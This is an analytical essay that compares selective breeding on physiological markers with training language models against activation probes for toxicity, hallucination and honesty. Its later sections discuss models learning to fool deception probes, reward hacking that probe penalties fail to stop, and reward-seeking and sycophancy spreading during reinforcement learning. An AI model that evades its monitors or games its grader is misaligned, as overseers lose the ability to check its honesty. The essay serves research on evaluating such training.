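Nine of the experiments had replicate lines or repeated the selection, and tested the same kind of target each time. The target changed as expected in four, partly in one and not at all in three, and moved the wrong way in one. That makes four failures in nine, compared with one in the other 21. Replication may explain the difference, because a single pair of lines can show a false success by chance. But seven of the nine concern brains or behaviour, and behaviour may be harder to change through a marker than fatness or udder health. Nine experiments are too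 few to distinguish between these explanations.

Only five of the nine also included unselected control lines. Two of those five succeeded, and both were mouse experiments on components of litter size. No marker outside the target trait has produced the expected result in an experiment with both replicates and controls.

This standard is slightly too strict for farm markers. The sheep and goats bred for low cell counts came from separate stocks, as did the Scottish and French chickens, so the experiments in each set partly replicate each other. Adding those two markers to the nine gives six successes out of 11.

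### Selecting on the target instead

In reciprocal tests, where animals were bred for the trait, the marker and the trait changed together more often, in seven of ten programmes. Tryon's maze-bright rats had more cholinesterase per gram, and selection for personality changed the hormone response of great tits. IGF-I was lower in two lines of efficient pigs, and VLDL was lower in lean broilers. Mice bred for problem solving had heavier brains, and mice bred for large litters released more eggs. The marker did not follow the trait in Olson's maze-bright rats or in wasps bred for fast learning. In French quail bred for short tonic immobility, corticosterone after restraint moved in the opposite direction to that expected from the Louisiana results.

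These successes are a poor guide to what happens when breeders select on the marker, as expected from the model by Bohren and colleagues. Breeding for cholinesterase did not improve maze learning, and breeding mice for more eggs produced few or no extra pups. Only three markers in the table worked in both directions: VLDL in broilers, brain weight in the Moscow mice and uterine capacity in mice.

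Researchers also use lines bred for a target trait to look for new markers. In *Genetic and phenotypic relationships between physiological traits and performance test traits in sheep*, Cameron and Cienfuegos-Rivas took blood from 151 sheep in lines bred for lean or fat carcasses, after feeding and after fasts of 30 and 54 hours. A breeder would still have to test any promising measurement by selecting on it.

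### Limits of the count

The 30 experiments are not a random sample of all attempts, because researchers tend to start with a marker that already looks promising and may not publish a programme whose target never changes. The 21 experiments without replicates include nine successes and no case where the target simply moved the wrong way. If their markers had no genetic link to their targets, drift would produce both results about equally often. Nine to none is too uneven for that, so either many of the markers work or researchers seldom publish the opposite result, and probably both are true. The partial results also include some opposite ones, such as the worse arthritis in pigs bred for strong immune responses.

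Whether selection appears to have changed the trait can depend on which trait is chosen as the target. Pottinger's *Selection of rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) lines for divergent stress responsiveness* summarises nine measures of reproduction and growth in the first generation of the cortisol lines. Eggs and young fish of the low line survived better than those of the high line, but the lines did not differ in the other seven measures, which include fecundity, hatching time and growth. A researcher could therefore report success with survival as the target, or decoupling with fecundity. The table uses growth because better farm performance was a goal from the start. Pottinger concluded that the low line is preferable to the high line on farms, but was unsure whether it is preferable to ordinary trout.

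In several other cases, researchers chose the target trait after the lines already existed. Overstreet's rats became a model of depression years after the selection began. Satterlee and Marin list many improvements in the low-hormone quail besides low fear, but these are weaker evidence because nobody predicted them and they all come from a single pair of lines.

Another quail experiment shows how misleading a single pair of lines can be. French researchers bred lines of quail for how strongly they sought company. The lines came to differ greatly in tests of sociability, isolation and fear, although the breeders had tried to keep tonic immobility from changing. *Evidence of Phenotypic and Genetic Relationships between Sociality, Emotional Reactivity and Production* reports that these behaviours were barely correlated in the grandchildren of a cross between the lines, and names genetic drift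 as one source of the original differences. Crosses also failed to support the expected link in the Berkeley rats and the Flinders rats. Most of the successes in the table have not been tested with crosses.

There does not seem to be an earlier systematic count of physiological markers and the traits they indicate. The closest is *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical*, which compared selection for higher and lower reproductive fitness. In 24 of 30 studies, the responses were unequal in the predicted direction. Realized heritability averaged 0.173 in lines selected upward and 0.259 in lines selected downward.

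Those figures are for direct responses, so they aren't evidence for or against the 13 successes. But the hormone lines of quail and finches also responded less in the useful direction, though the trout lines did not.

*Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution of Tetrahymena thermophila* (Tarkington and Zufall, 2024) reports that populations of a single-celled organism that adapted to one environment often improved in others too, sometimes by more than in their own. This is more encouraging than the animal experiments, but each population was adapting as a whole, and nobody was selecting on a single measurement. Tarkington and Zufall still consider it unclear when correlated responses will arise and in which direction.

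### Causes of decoupling

Four causes can explain most of the failures and partial results, although the evidence for them varies.

Sometimes the marker measured a different quantity from the one the breeder had in mind. Roderick's high-enzyme rats had more cholinesterase per gram of brain but not significantly more in total, because their brains were smaller.

In other experiments, another part of the outcome compensated. The rabbits released about two more eggs, but prenatal survival fell by 12%.

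Some effects held only in certain settings. Low-cortisol trout grew better than high-cortisol trout when they shared a tank, but not when each line had its own tank. The setting can also affect some traits differently from others. The journey to Norway reversed which line won fights, but Pottinger, in *Selective breeding to improve welfare in farmed fish*, lists better growth and feed conversion after that journey among the low-cortisol line's possible advantages.

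Finally, the original correlation may not have been genetic. Training alone, for instance, raised cholinesterase in the Berkeley rats. Pryor also describes rats of a single strain that solved a series of reversal problems. The correlation between errors and cholinesterase activity was 0.81 in rats from enriched cages and 0.53 in isolated rats, so its strength depended on how the rats had lived. In both groups, rats with more enzyme tended to make more errors, contrary to the researchers' first theory that more enzyme meant better learning.

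These causes can overlap, as they did for cholinesterase, and they are hard to tell apart afterwards. Identifying compensation requires measuring the steps between marker and target, as the pig researchers did when they counted embryos at several stages of pregnancy. Ruling out a non-genetic correlation requires good estimates from relatives. Johnson, Zimmerman and colleagues noted in *Influencing prolificacy of sows by selection for physiological factors* that very few such estimates existed for the traits they reviewed. Nobody has established why the wasps' larger brains did not improve their memory, or why the high-hormone finches took more risks.

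### Does the marker's causal position matter?

The experiments don't support the simple rule that a marker works better if it helps to cause the target trait than if it results from it. The reasoning behind the rule is that changing a cause should change its effect, whereas a breeder can suppress a symptom without changing its cause.

In the eight experiments on litter size, the marker is part of the target trait, and five succeeded. In 14 others, the marker is plausibly one of several influences on the target, as brain size is on learning and antibodies are on disease resistance, and only four succeeded. In another seven, the marker is mainly a consequence or by-product, such as the cells in infected milk or the corticosterone that a frightened quail releases, and three succeeded. The honeybee proteins could belong to either of the last two groups.

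The grouping is rough, and a marker's group can depend on the target trait. Corticosterone is probably a cause of poor resistance to Marek's disease but may be only a consequence of fear. Trout cortisol counts as a contributor to growth because Pottinger treats it as a cause of many of the harmful effects of stress. Pottinger and Carrick (2001) left open whether the link between cortisol and winning fights was causal, so its group for fighting is unknown. Moving a few cases between groups would change the proportions, but it would be hard to make contributing causes look clearly better than consequences.

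The number of routes to the target trait that a marker reflects may matter more, which would explain why milk cell counts did better than antibodies or ovulation rate. Land argued similarly in 1981 that, because many genes affect a trait, measuring the direct products of genes was unlikely to identify the best animals. He looked instead for physiological systems that combine the effects of many genes. The failure of cholinesterase as a marker fits his argument well.

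Several cases do not fit this explanation. VLDL reflects only about half of the fat that broilers store, yet selecting on it made them much leaner. Selecting on the honeybee proteins worked even though they are direct products of genes, perhaps because the researchers used 13 of them and kept checking the panel against behaviour. Worm egg counts should reflect most kinds of resistance, but some resistant sheep still had diarrhoea. The explanation also came from these experiments, so testing it requires new ones.

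The work on trout suggests one such experiment. Pottinger suppressed the fish's own ACTH with the drug dexamethasone and then injected ACTH. The lines still differed in cortisol, which supports the view that part of the difference lies in the gland. He asked whether breeders should look at the threshold that triggers the hormone response instead of the size of the response. A fish that needs a stronger disturbance before it releases any cortisol may really be harder to alarm.

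## Training AI models on their internal activations

AI developers can train a language model on a reading of its internal state, much as breeders select animals by hormone level. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. These numbers, called *activations*, sometimes contain information missing from the model's answer, so researchers hope to use them to train for dispositions that are hard to judge from text, such as honesty.

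### How a probe reads activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted probes for toxic language to Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They gave the model toxic comments from online discussions and recorded its activations while it wrote replies of up to 64 tokens. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the reply to get a single list of numbers. A separate text-only classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not.

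From 500 labelled replies, a standard statistical method called logistic regression finds a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, and a constant, b. The probe's score for a new list of activations, h, is

score = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products. Suppose a model had only three activations, h = (2, 1, −1), and the probe had w = (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −1. The score would be 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.7. The probe classifies the reply as toxic if the score is positive, and a further formula converts 0.7 into a probability of about 67%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and b sets the cutoff along it.

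Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, the chance that a random toxic reply gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks replies, so a probe can have a high AUC and still misclassify many replies because its cutoff is too high or too low.

A high AUC also does not show that the probe has found what makes the model write toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different sets of 500 replies and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.25, so quite different directions can predict toxicity from the same model's activations. To learn whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers must change the activations along it and see what the model writes.

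### From monitoring to training

A developer who only monitors a model with a probe leaves the model unchanged. The developer may use the probe's score to decide whether to block a reply or send it to a person for review. Training on the score changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes every input.

One method adds the probe's output to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

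loss = text loss + λ · p

The text loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text, p is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probe is a simple formula, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each activation would change p and adjust the model's weights accordingly.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The developer can use the probe's score as the reward or subtract it from another reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the second version as r − λs, where r is the ordinary reward, s is the score for an unwanted trait, and λ is the weight given to that score. The algorithm uses only the value of this reward and does not compute gradients through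 the probe.

Developers can also use a probe to choose examples for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They sample several responses to a prompt and pair the responses with the lowest and highest toxicity scores.

A probe that works well as a monitor can work poorly as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a probe may classify test examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between responses, so such a probe would provide almost no signal. The paper therefore measures the variation in reward before training starts.

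With any of these methods, a better probe score after training is weak evidence of better behaviour, because the training was designed to improve that score. Researchers have to measure the behaviour separately.

### Toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz tried two of these methods on Gemma. For DPO, they sampled five replies to each of 10,000 prompts and used either probes or the text classifier to choose the pairs. For the penalty method, they trained the model on toxic comments, as a developer might when using unfiltered web text, and used probes to limit how toxic it became. Before training, 22 to 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table gives the results after training, with AUCs for the probes used in training, probes held out of training, and new probes fitted afterwards.

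| Training | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

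Each percentage comes from 100 replies after a single training run. In samples of that size, a drop from 23 to 14 toxic replies would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the penalty's apparent benefit is only three replies. The experiment suggests that DPO with probes reduces toxicity, but it provides very little evidence about the penalty. The toxic replies were counted without using the probes, but by the same text classifier that had labelled the examples for them, so the check was not fully independent.

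The probes kept most of their accuracy. With one probe as a penalty, its AUC was a little lower than without the penalty, and refitting the probe removed the difference. Unexpectedly, probe accuracy was lowest after DPO with the text classifier, which used no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes encourages the model to preserve the differences that the probes detect. Alternatively, after training with the classifier, the model may have written too few toxic replies to fit or test a probe well.

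Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether DPO had removed the toxic content from the model's internal processing or only from its replies. Toxicity is also an easy case, since a text classifier can recognise it. They used it as a first test and did not expect probes to do better than the classifier.

### False claims

Factual accuracy is harder to train for because checking a claim takes a web search. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained the larger Gemma 3 12B on questions that call for long factual answers.

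The researchers first had the model answer about 21,000 questions several times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, picked out about five million claims and checked each one twice. It labeled 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The researchers then used these labels to fit one probe that locates claims in an answer and another that estimates whether a claim is false. These probes are more elaborate than w · h + b because they combine activations from many tokens.

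When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to write a short continuation that keeps, corrects or retracts it. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempts to correct false claims succeeded, although 69% of its retractions identified the right error. The researchers fitted two more probes to Gemini's grades of these attempts, one for corrections and one for retractions, and used the probes' scores as the main part of the reward. Gemma also judged whether each attempt was readable and specific.

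The researchers passed the text that the model wrote during training through a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and the reward probes read the copy's activations instead of the model's own. The model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Gemini's web searches would have cost at least $344,000.

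On 999 new questions, hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of this reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. By Gemini's count, the original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8 without the probes running, 10% fewer. Inserting the model's corrections and retractions into the answer as it was being written reduced the count to about 9.6, a further drop of 35% of the original number, partly because later sentences no longer built on early mistakes. The remaining 13 percentage points come from crediting the model for false claims it successfully corrected or retracted, minus true claims it wrongly changed.

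Generating 32 possible responses to every flagged claim and using the probes to choose one contributes little to the 58% reduction, since the published figures imply a reduction of about 57% with a single response. The surrounding system contributes much more. The untrained Gemma achieved a 31% reduction with the same probes and insertions, so training added about 26 percentage points within that system. In a single run, ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training data reached 39% and hardly changed how many false claims the model made on its own.

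The evidence for greater accuracy comes from Gemini, which judged the final answers by searching the web, rather than from the probes' scores. But Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes, using the same instructions, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both the probes and the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern. When the system inserted no corrections, the trained model made as many claims per answer as it had before training, so it had not simply become vaguer.

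Training also made Gemma worse at keeping true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. It kept about 37% of them before training and none afterwards. The reward scheme gave credit only for corrections and retractions, so the model seems to have learned to correct or retract whatever was flagged. The 58% already accounts for these errors, which were fairly rare, at about one per answer. In about 3% of answers, however, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about a real court case, Gemma began to deny knowing the case and kept retracting its own statements.

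The reward probes still worked after training. When they read the trained model's activations to choose among 32 responses, the model corrected 23% and retracted 32% of the false claims the system had caught. The results were almost identical when the probes read the frozen copy's activations instead. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, argues that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change it.

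### Honesty, harmful requests and other traits

The clearest recent result on honesty comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen. Their simplest probe computes w · h + b for every token in a response, with a positive score indicating dishonesty or harmful content. The loss for each token is

max(0, 1 + score)

so it falls to zero once the score reaches −1. A second term limits how far the model drifts from its original answers to ordinary requests.

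Training on a fixed harmfulness probe brought the loss to zero, but the models' answers stayed fairly harmful. Training on a probe that was updated after every training step made the answers much less harmful.

To improve honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on updated probes and tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. This is better evidence than a drop in the probe's own score, because the probes came from a different dataset of instructed lies and another AI model judged the answers. With 100 test questions, the smaller gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the margins of error are wide. The researchers also used MASK scores to help choose which versions of the model to report, which probably makes the gains look somewhat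 larger than they are.

The harmfulness results show why someone has to read the responses as well. After training on updated probes, the models almost never refused a harmful request openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. These answers are harmless, but a developer would want a plain refusal. After the honesty training, by contrast, the model usually challenged the false premise in coherent prose.

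Bhalla and colleagues tested a wider range of traits by first adding them to a model. They altered 5% of the training examples for Llama 3.1 8B to teach it one of five traits, including overconfidence, excessive formality and avoidance of conflict. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward then substantially reduced it in the model's responses, though by varying amounts. These traits were new and the researchers knew exactly what they had added, so a trait that developed during ordinary training might be harder to remove.

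Training against deception detectors has sometimes taught models to satisfy the detector without making them honest. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalties from probes often failed to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its tasks, although better-designed monitors helped in some settings.

Some researchers now include a second measurement from the start. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes training with a probe that detects whether a hint in the question influenced the model's answer. It also reports a separate measure based on the model's behaviour, to check that any improvement is not limited to the probe.

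### How long a probe stays accurate

Probes lose accuracy even when the model isn't trained on them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage ended at 0.792. A drop in accuracy after training on a probe is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model trained similarly but without the probe. Wehner and Fritz included such comparisons, but Prasad and colleagues mainly compared the trained model with the original.

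A probe can also keep ranking cases well after its original cutoff has stopped working. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded it for answering "derivable" without a proof, and in some runs it came to give that answer almost every time. A probe fitted before this training, and not used in it, still ranked derivable conclusions above underivable ones, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 in ten such models. With its original cutoff, however, it classified 55 to 98% of the underivable conclusions as derivable. The models' activations still contained the correct answer, but a developer who relied on the old cutoff would have missed most of the false "derivable" answers.

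Refitting a probe after training usually restores its accuracy. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, refitted probes had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 in the original model, and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89. But refitting requires new activations and trustworthy labels. A text classifier can supply labels for toxicity, but reliable labels are lacking for a model that lies skilfully, which is much of the reason for wanting a probe.

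People disagree about whether developers should train models on their activations at all. Critics call it "the most forbidden technique" because a model might learn to defeat the tools people need to check it. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that the method could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to research whether it is. Nanda is unsure whether using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and expects little immediate risk or benefit because it would be so awkward to add to their training.

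## What the breeding experiments suggest about such training

A developer who trains a model by penalising its score on a deception probe is in much the same position as the breeders who selected quail by their corticosterone levels. Both act on an internal measurement to try to change a lasting tendency in behaviour, and both can improve the measurement without learning whether the tendency has changed.

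### The comparison term by term

| In breeding | In training |
|---|---|
| Marker, such as corticosterone after restraint | Probe score |
| Target trait, such as fearfulness | Disposition, such as honesty |
| Phenotypic correlation between marker and trait | The probe's accuracy before training |
| Genetic correlation | Whether the changes that training can make to the score also change the disposition |
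| Genetic drift | Differences between runs with different random seeds |
| Unselected control line | A copy trained in the same way without the probe score |

A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples.

A probe's AUC, like a phenotypic correlation, can reflect shared circumstances. For example, a probe fitted to instructed lies may partly detect the instruction to lie.

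The counterpart of the genetic correlation is harder to identify because it depends on which changes training can make. The invented probe with three activations had weights w = (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) and gave h = (2, 1, −1) a score of 0.7. Suppose training has to lower that score to −1. The smallest change in the activations that does so is to subtract 3.4 · w, which leaves (0.3, −0.02, 0.36). This will probably change the answer if later layers rely on the direction of w to produce it, but if they hardly use that direction, the model can tell the same lie with a lower score.

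Training could also subtract the same amount from the activations of every response. Every score would then fall by 1.7 and the order would stay the same, so the AUC would not change either. A developer who saw a lower average score and a probe that still ranked responses correctly might conclude that the model had become more honest, even though it could be writing exactly the same text.

The same kind of probe can therefore succeed under one training method and fail under another, as the updated and fixed harmfulness probes did in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments. Where a breeder estimates a genetic correlation from relatives, a developer could briefly train several copies of a model at different penalty strengths and compare the change in behaviour with the change in probe score.

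### An equation for both

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the responses a model might write as a population. Each response has a score s for some trait, and T is the average score, with likelier responses counting for more. A training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor ω. The average then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω · Δs)

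where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both over the old model's responses. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The first term is positive if responses with more of the trait become likelier. The second covers changes in the score of the same response, Δs.

The formula for a correlated response is a special case. Let s be an animal's breeding value for the target trait, A_Y, and let ω be its contribution to the next generation relative to the average animal's. Offspring receive the average of their parents' breeding values, apart from chance, so the second term is zero. If ω rises in a straight line with the marker X, its slope is i / σ_PX, and

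Cov(ω, A_Y) = (i / σ_PX) · r_G · σ_AX · σ_AY = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY

The breeder's formula is more useful for prediction because a breeder can estimate the heritabilities and the genetic correlation before starting. In training, ω comes from comparing the model before and after the step. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them.

The second term matters most for probes. A flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero for traits of the text. But training can change the activations that the same text produces. In the example where every score falls by 1.7, no response becomes more likely, and the whole change is in the second term. A developer can check for this by running the old and new models on the same fixed responses. If the scores fall on identical text, training has changed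 the activations the probe measures, and some of the apparent improvement does not come from changes in what the model writes.

Soubki and colleagues removed the second term from one experiment by training only the layers after the one they measured. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic word problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 internal features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to a concept. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Features correlated with reward at the start mostly became more active, and negatively correlated ones became less active. Most of this happened in the first three to five steps, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. The equation's estimates matched the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98, but the equation is true by definition, so the comparison mainly tests whether the sampling was good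 enough.

Their experiment on *sycophancy*, here the tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, is more informative for breeding. They trained another small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints that were right between 10 and 90% of the time, and again rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs out of three ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right half the time, one run in three did. The models trained with worse hints or none did not. Following hints was never rewarded directly, but it spread because it often coincided with a correct answer.

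### Why some traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines more generally which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures separately. Like quantitative genetics, it treats the spread of a trait as the result of measurable selection. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

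An earlier model, *Physics of RL*, explains why variety might have this effect. Its equations are close to *replicator dynamics*, which describe how competing types spread in a population. In the simplest version, a trait's share p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the trait's advantage over the alternative. The covariance in the Price equation takes the same form when each response either has the trait or lacks it. A trait that no response shows has p = 0 and cannot spread, just as selection cannot act on animals that are all alike.

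In this model, an AI can earn reward through skills specific to one task or by reasoning about what the grader wants. Reasoning about the grader can win out on a single task if it starts with an advantage, or if the AI improves at it quickly enough to catch up. Adding tasks favors it further when practice on one task carries over to others. The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that improving task-specific skills doesn't help an AI that reasons about the grader.

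If the prediction is right, training a model on a probe across many tasks could strengthen its honesty, a general habit of satisfying whatever measure is applied to it, or both. Quail cannot work out what a breeder wants, so the animal experiments are no guide to how often training would strengthen that habit.

### Where the comparison is weak

Breeders can only choose among animals that exist, so the quail's low hormone response had to appear before breeders could select for it. Reinforcement learning and DPO are fairly similar, because they favour some of the responses that a model already writes. The penalty method is much less like breeding, because by calculating through the probe it can find changes that no ordinary response would have revealed. It should therefore fail by exploiting weaknesses in the probe more often than the breeding record suggests.

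Animals also have to survive, which limits how far selection can push a marker such as VLDL. A model has no such limit unless the developer adds one to the loss, so training can more easily reach extreme and useless solutions, such as the garbled answers to harmful requests.

A training step is not comparable to a generation of breeding. Training can take thousands of steps, while the longest breeding experiments last dozens of generations, but one step may change a model very little. The change in the score is a better guide to the strength of training than the number of steps. The low-VLDL broilers almost stopped getting leaner while their marker kept falling, so a short training run that improves honesty is weak evidence about a long one.

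The remaining differences favour AI researchers. They can start every run from an identical copy, keep the original for comparison, test it on thousands of prompts, and repeat the experiment in days. They can also fill in a table of correlated responses, which would take breeders decades. megasilverfist (2026) reports such a table for 24 tendencies in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*. The group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each tendency and measured how the others changed, much as breeders compare high and low lines.

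People were also invited to predict the experiment's results. The rank correlations between their predictions and the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.36, depending on the entry and the scoring rule, and the maximum possible was 0.85. People can evidently predict something about which tendencies change together, but not nearly well enough to replace the measurements. The experiment used training on behaviour, so it does not show how widely the effects of training on a probe would spread.

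### Byrnes's defence and the objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the usual warning that a model trained on its own activations may learn to evade the probe. But early in 2026 he argued that some versions of the method deserve study, because the human brain seems to use one. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to a belief, which is a pattern of activity inside a learned model of the world.

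According to Byrnes, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways, so people don't simply learn to stop having the unpleasant belief. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while reward changes what a person wants. Reward can make someone want to help the friend, but it does not directly rewrite the belief that triggered it. Language models have no such division, which Byrnes calls a huge difference between them and brains.

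He later found a gap in his own argument. Suppose an AI already has two ways to deceive, only one of which sets off the probe. If the AI happens to use the other, reward will make it more common, though reward will not create it. Likewise, selection for low corticosterone keeps any bird that already has a weak adrenal gland, however frightened the bird is, though selection does not create the weakness. Byrnes's separation would therefore make training on a probe more like breeding, which still went wrong fairly often.

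One commenter objected that human sympathy might survive only because an accurate idea of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that the idea can stay accurate even if the reward system stops responding to it. He thinks, for example, that many autistic adults have such strong innate reactions to things like eye contact that they learn to avoid triggering them, but still understand perfectly well when someone is angry. Another commenter doubted that the brain has such a mechanism for anything as complicated as caring about other minds. Byrnes accepts that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than in theory.

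The idea is also hard to apply to current models. One proposal is to let the probe's reward change only the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or how to give it some without making it less capable. Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that learns the way human brains do, using an algorithm he describes in *My AGI safety research* (2026) as different from language models and more powerful. His argument suits that kind of system best.

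Prasad and colleagues partly achieved this separation by using a frozen copy of Gemma, and Soubki and colleagues did so by freezing layers. Freezing blocks the easiest way to lower a score without changing behaviour, but a model can still find text that misleads the probe. Soubki and colleagues also think that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training.

### How to test a trained model

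The original model is a necessary control but not a sufficient one, because any further training can change behaviour. Falconer's control mice became less fertile along with the selected ones, and a model may similarly become blunter or more cautious for reasons unrelated to the probe. A second control should go through the same training without the probe's score. In reinforcement learning, a stricter version would shuffle the scores among the responses, just as breeders choose the parents of a control line at random. If the training uses a penalty calculated through the probe, a random direction of the same length could replace the probe's weights. If honesty improves as much with the random direction, the probe's information did not cause the improvement.

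Developers also need to repeat the training with several seeds. A single sycophancy run with mostly correct hints could have suggested either that such training is harmless or that it ruins the model. An average would also mislead, because two runs that follow every hint and one that follows none average to two thirds, a rate that none of the runs shows. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) criticises reducing different learning histories to a single average or best result. The run is the unit of comparison, as the line is in breeding, so four probe-trained runs that all beat four controls are better evidence than ten thousand answers from one run.

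Training runs that start from the same model with different random seeds are like replicate lines bred from the same founders, because they all inherit the starting model's peculiarities. Testing other models helps show whether a result depends on those peculiarities. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning had made a model more inclined to please its grader, but the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. The two models were trained differently, so the original finding may well hold for the model it came from, but it is not a general rule.

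Researchers then have to measure the disposition without the probe, and preferably without the system that labelled the probe's examples. For honesty, this means asking questions whose answers people can check, in situations that give the model an incentive to lie. A refitted probe can show whether the activations still contain the information, but it measures the marker rather than the disposition. The test also has to be large enough to detect the expected change. Large tests are much easier to run on models than on animals, so a small sample is rarely a good reason for an unclear result.

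Some of these situations should be unlike the training. Tests in the home tanks would not have revealed that a lorry journey could reverse the results of the trout's fights. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which an agent behaves as trained in the situations that training covered and follows its own bias elsewhere. Training can shift that bias, so good behaviour may spread to new situations. But if the agent can adopt any combination of biases, it can behave well where trained and stay the same everywhere else. A developer does not know in advance how flexible a language model is in this way, so tests that resemble the training examples are not enough. Testing should also include long tasks, other languages and cases with few signs that the model is being tested.

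Repeating the tests during training is also useful. If the probe's score keeps improving after honesty stops improving, further training on the probe is probably changing only the marker, and the developer should stop training or refit the probe.

The reverse test is to train another copy on honest behaviour, without using the probe, and then measure the probe's scores. A developer should look at the average score as well as the AUC. If behaviour improves but the score does not, the probe may be measuring something other than honesty, or training may have moved the information to another direction. Refitting the probe helps to distinguish these possibilities. If the score does improve, the developer has a good reason to try training on it, but doing so may not improve behaviour. The Berkeley group found this kind of one-way effect with cholinesterase.
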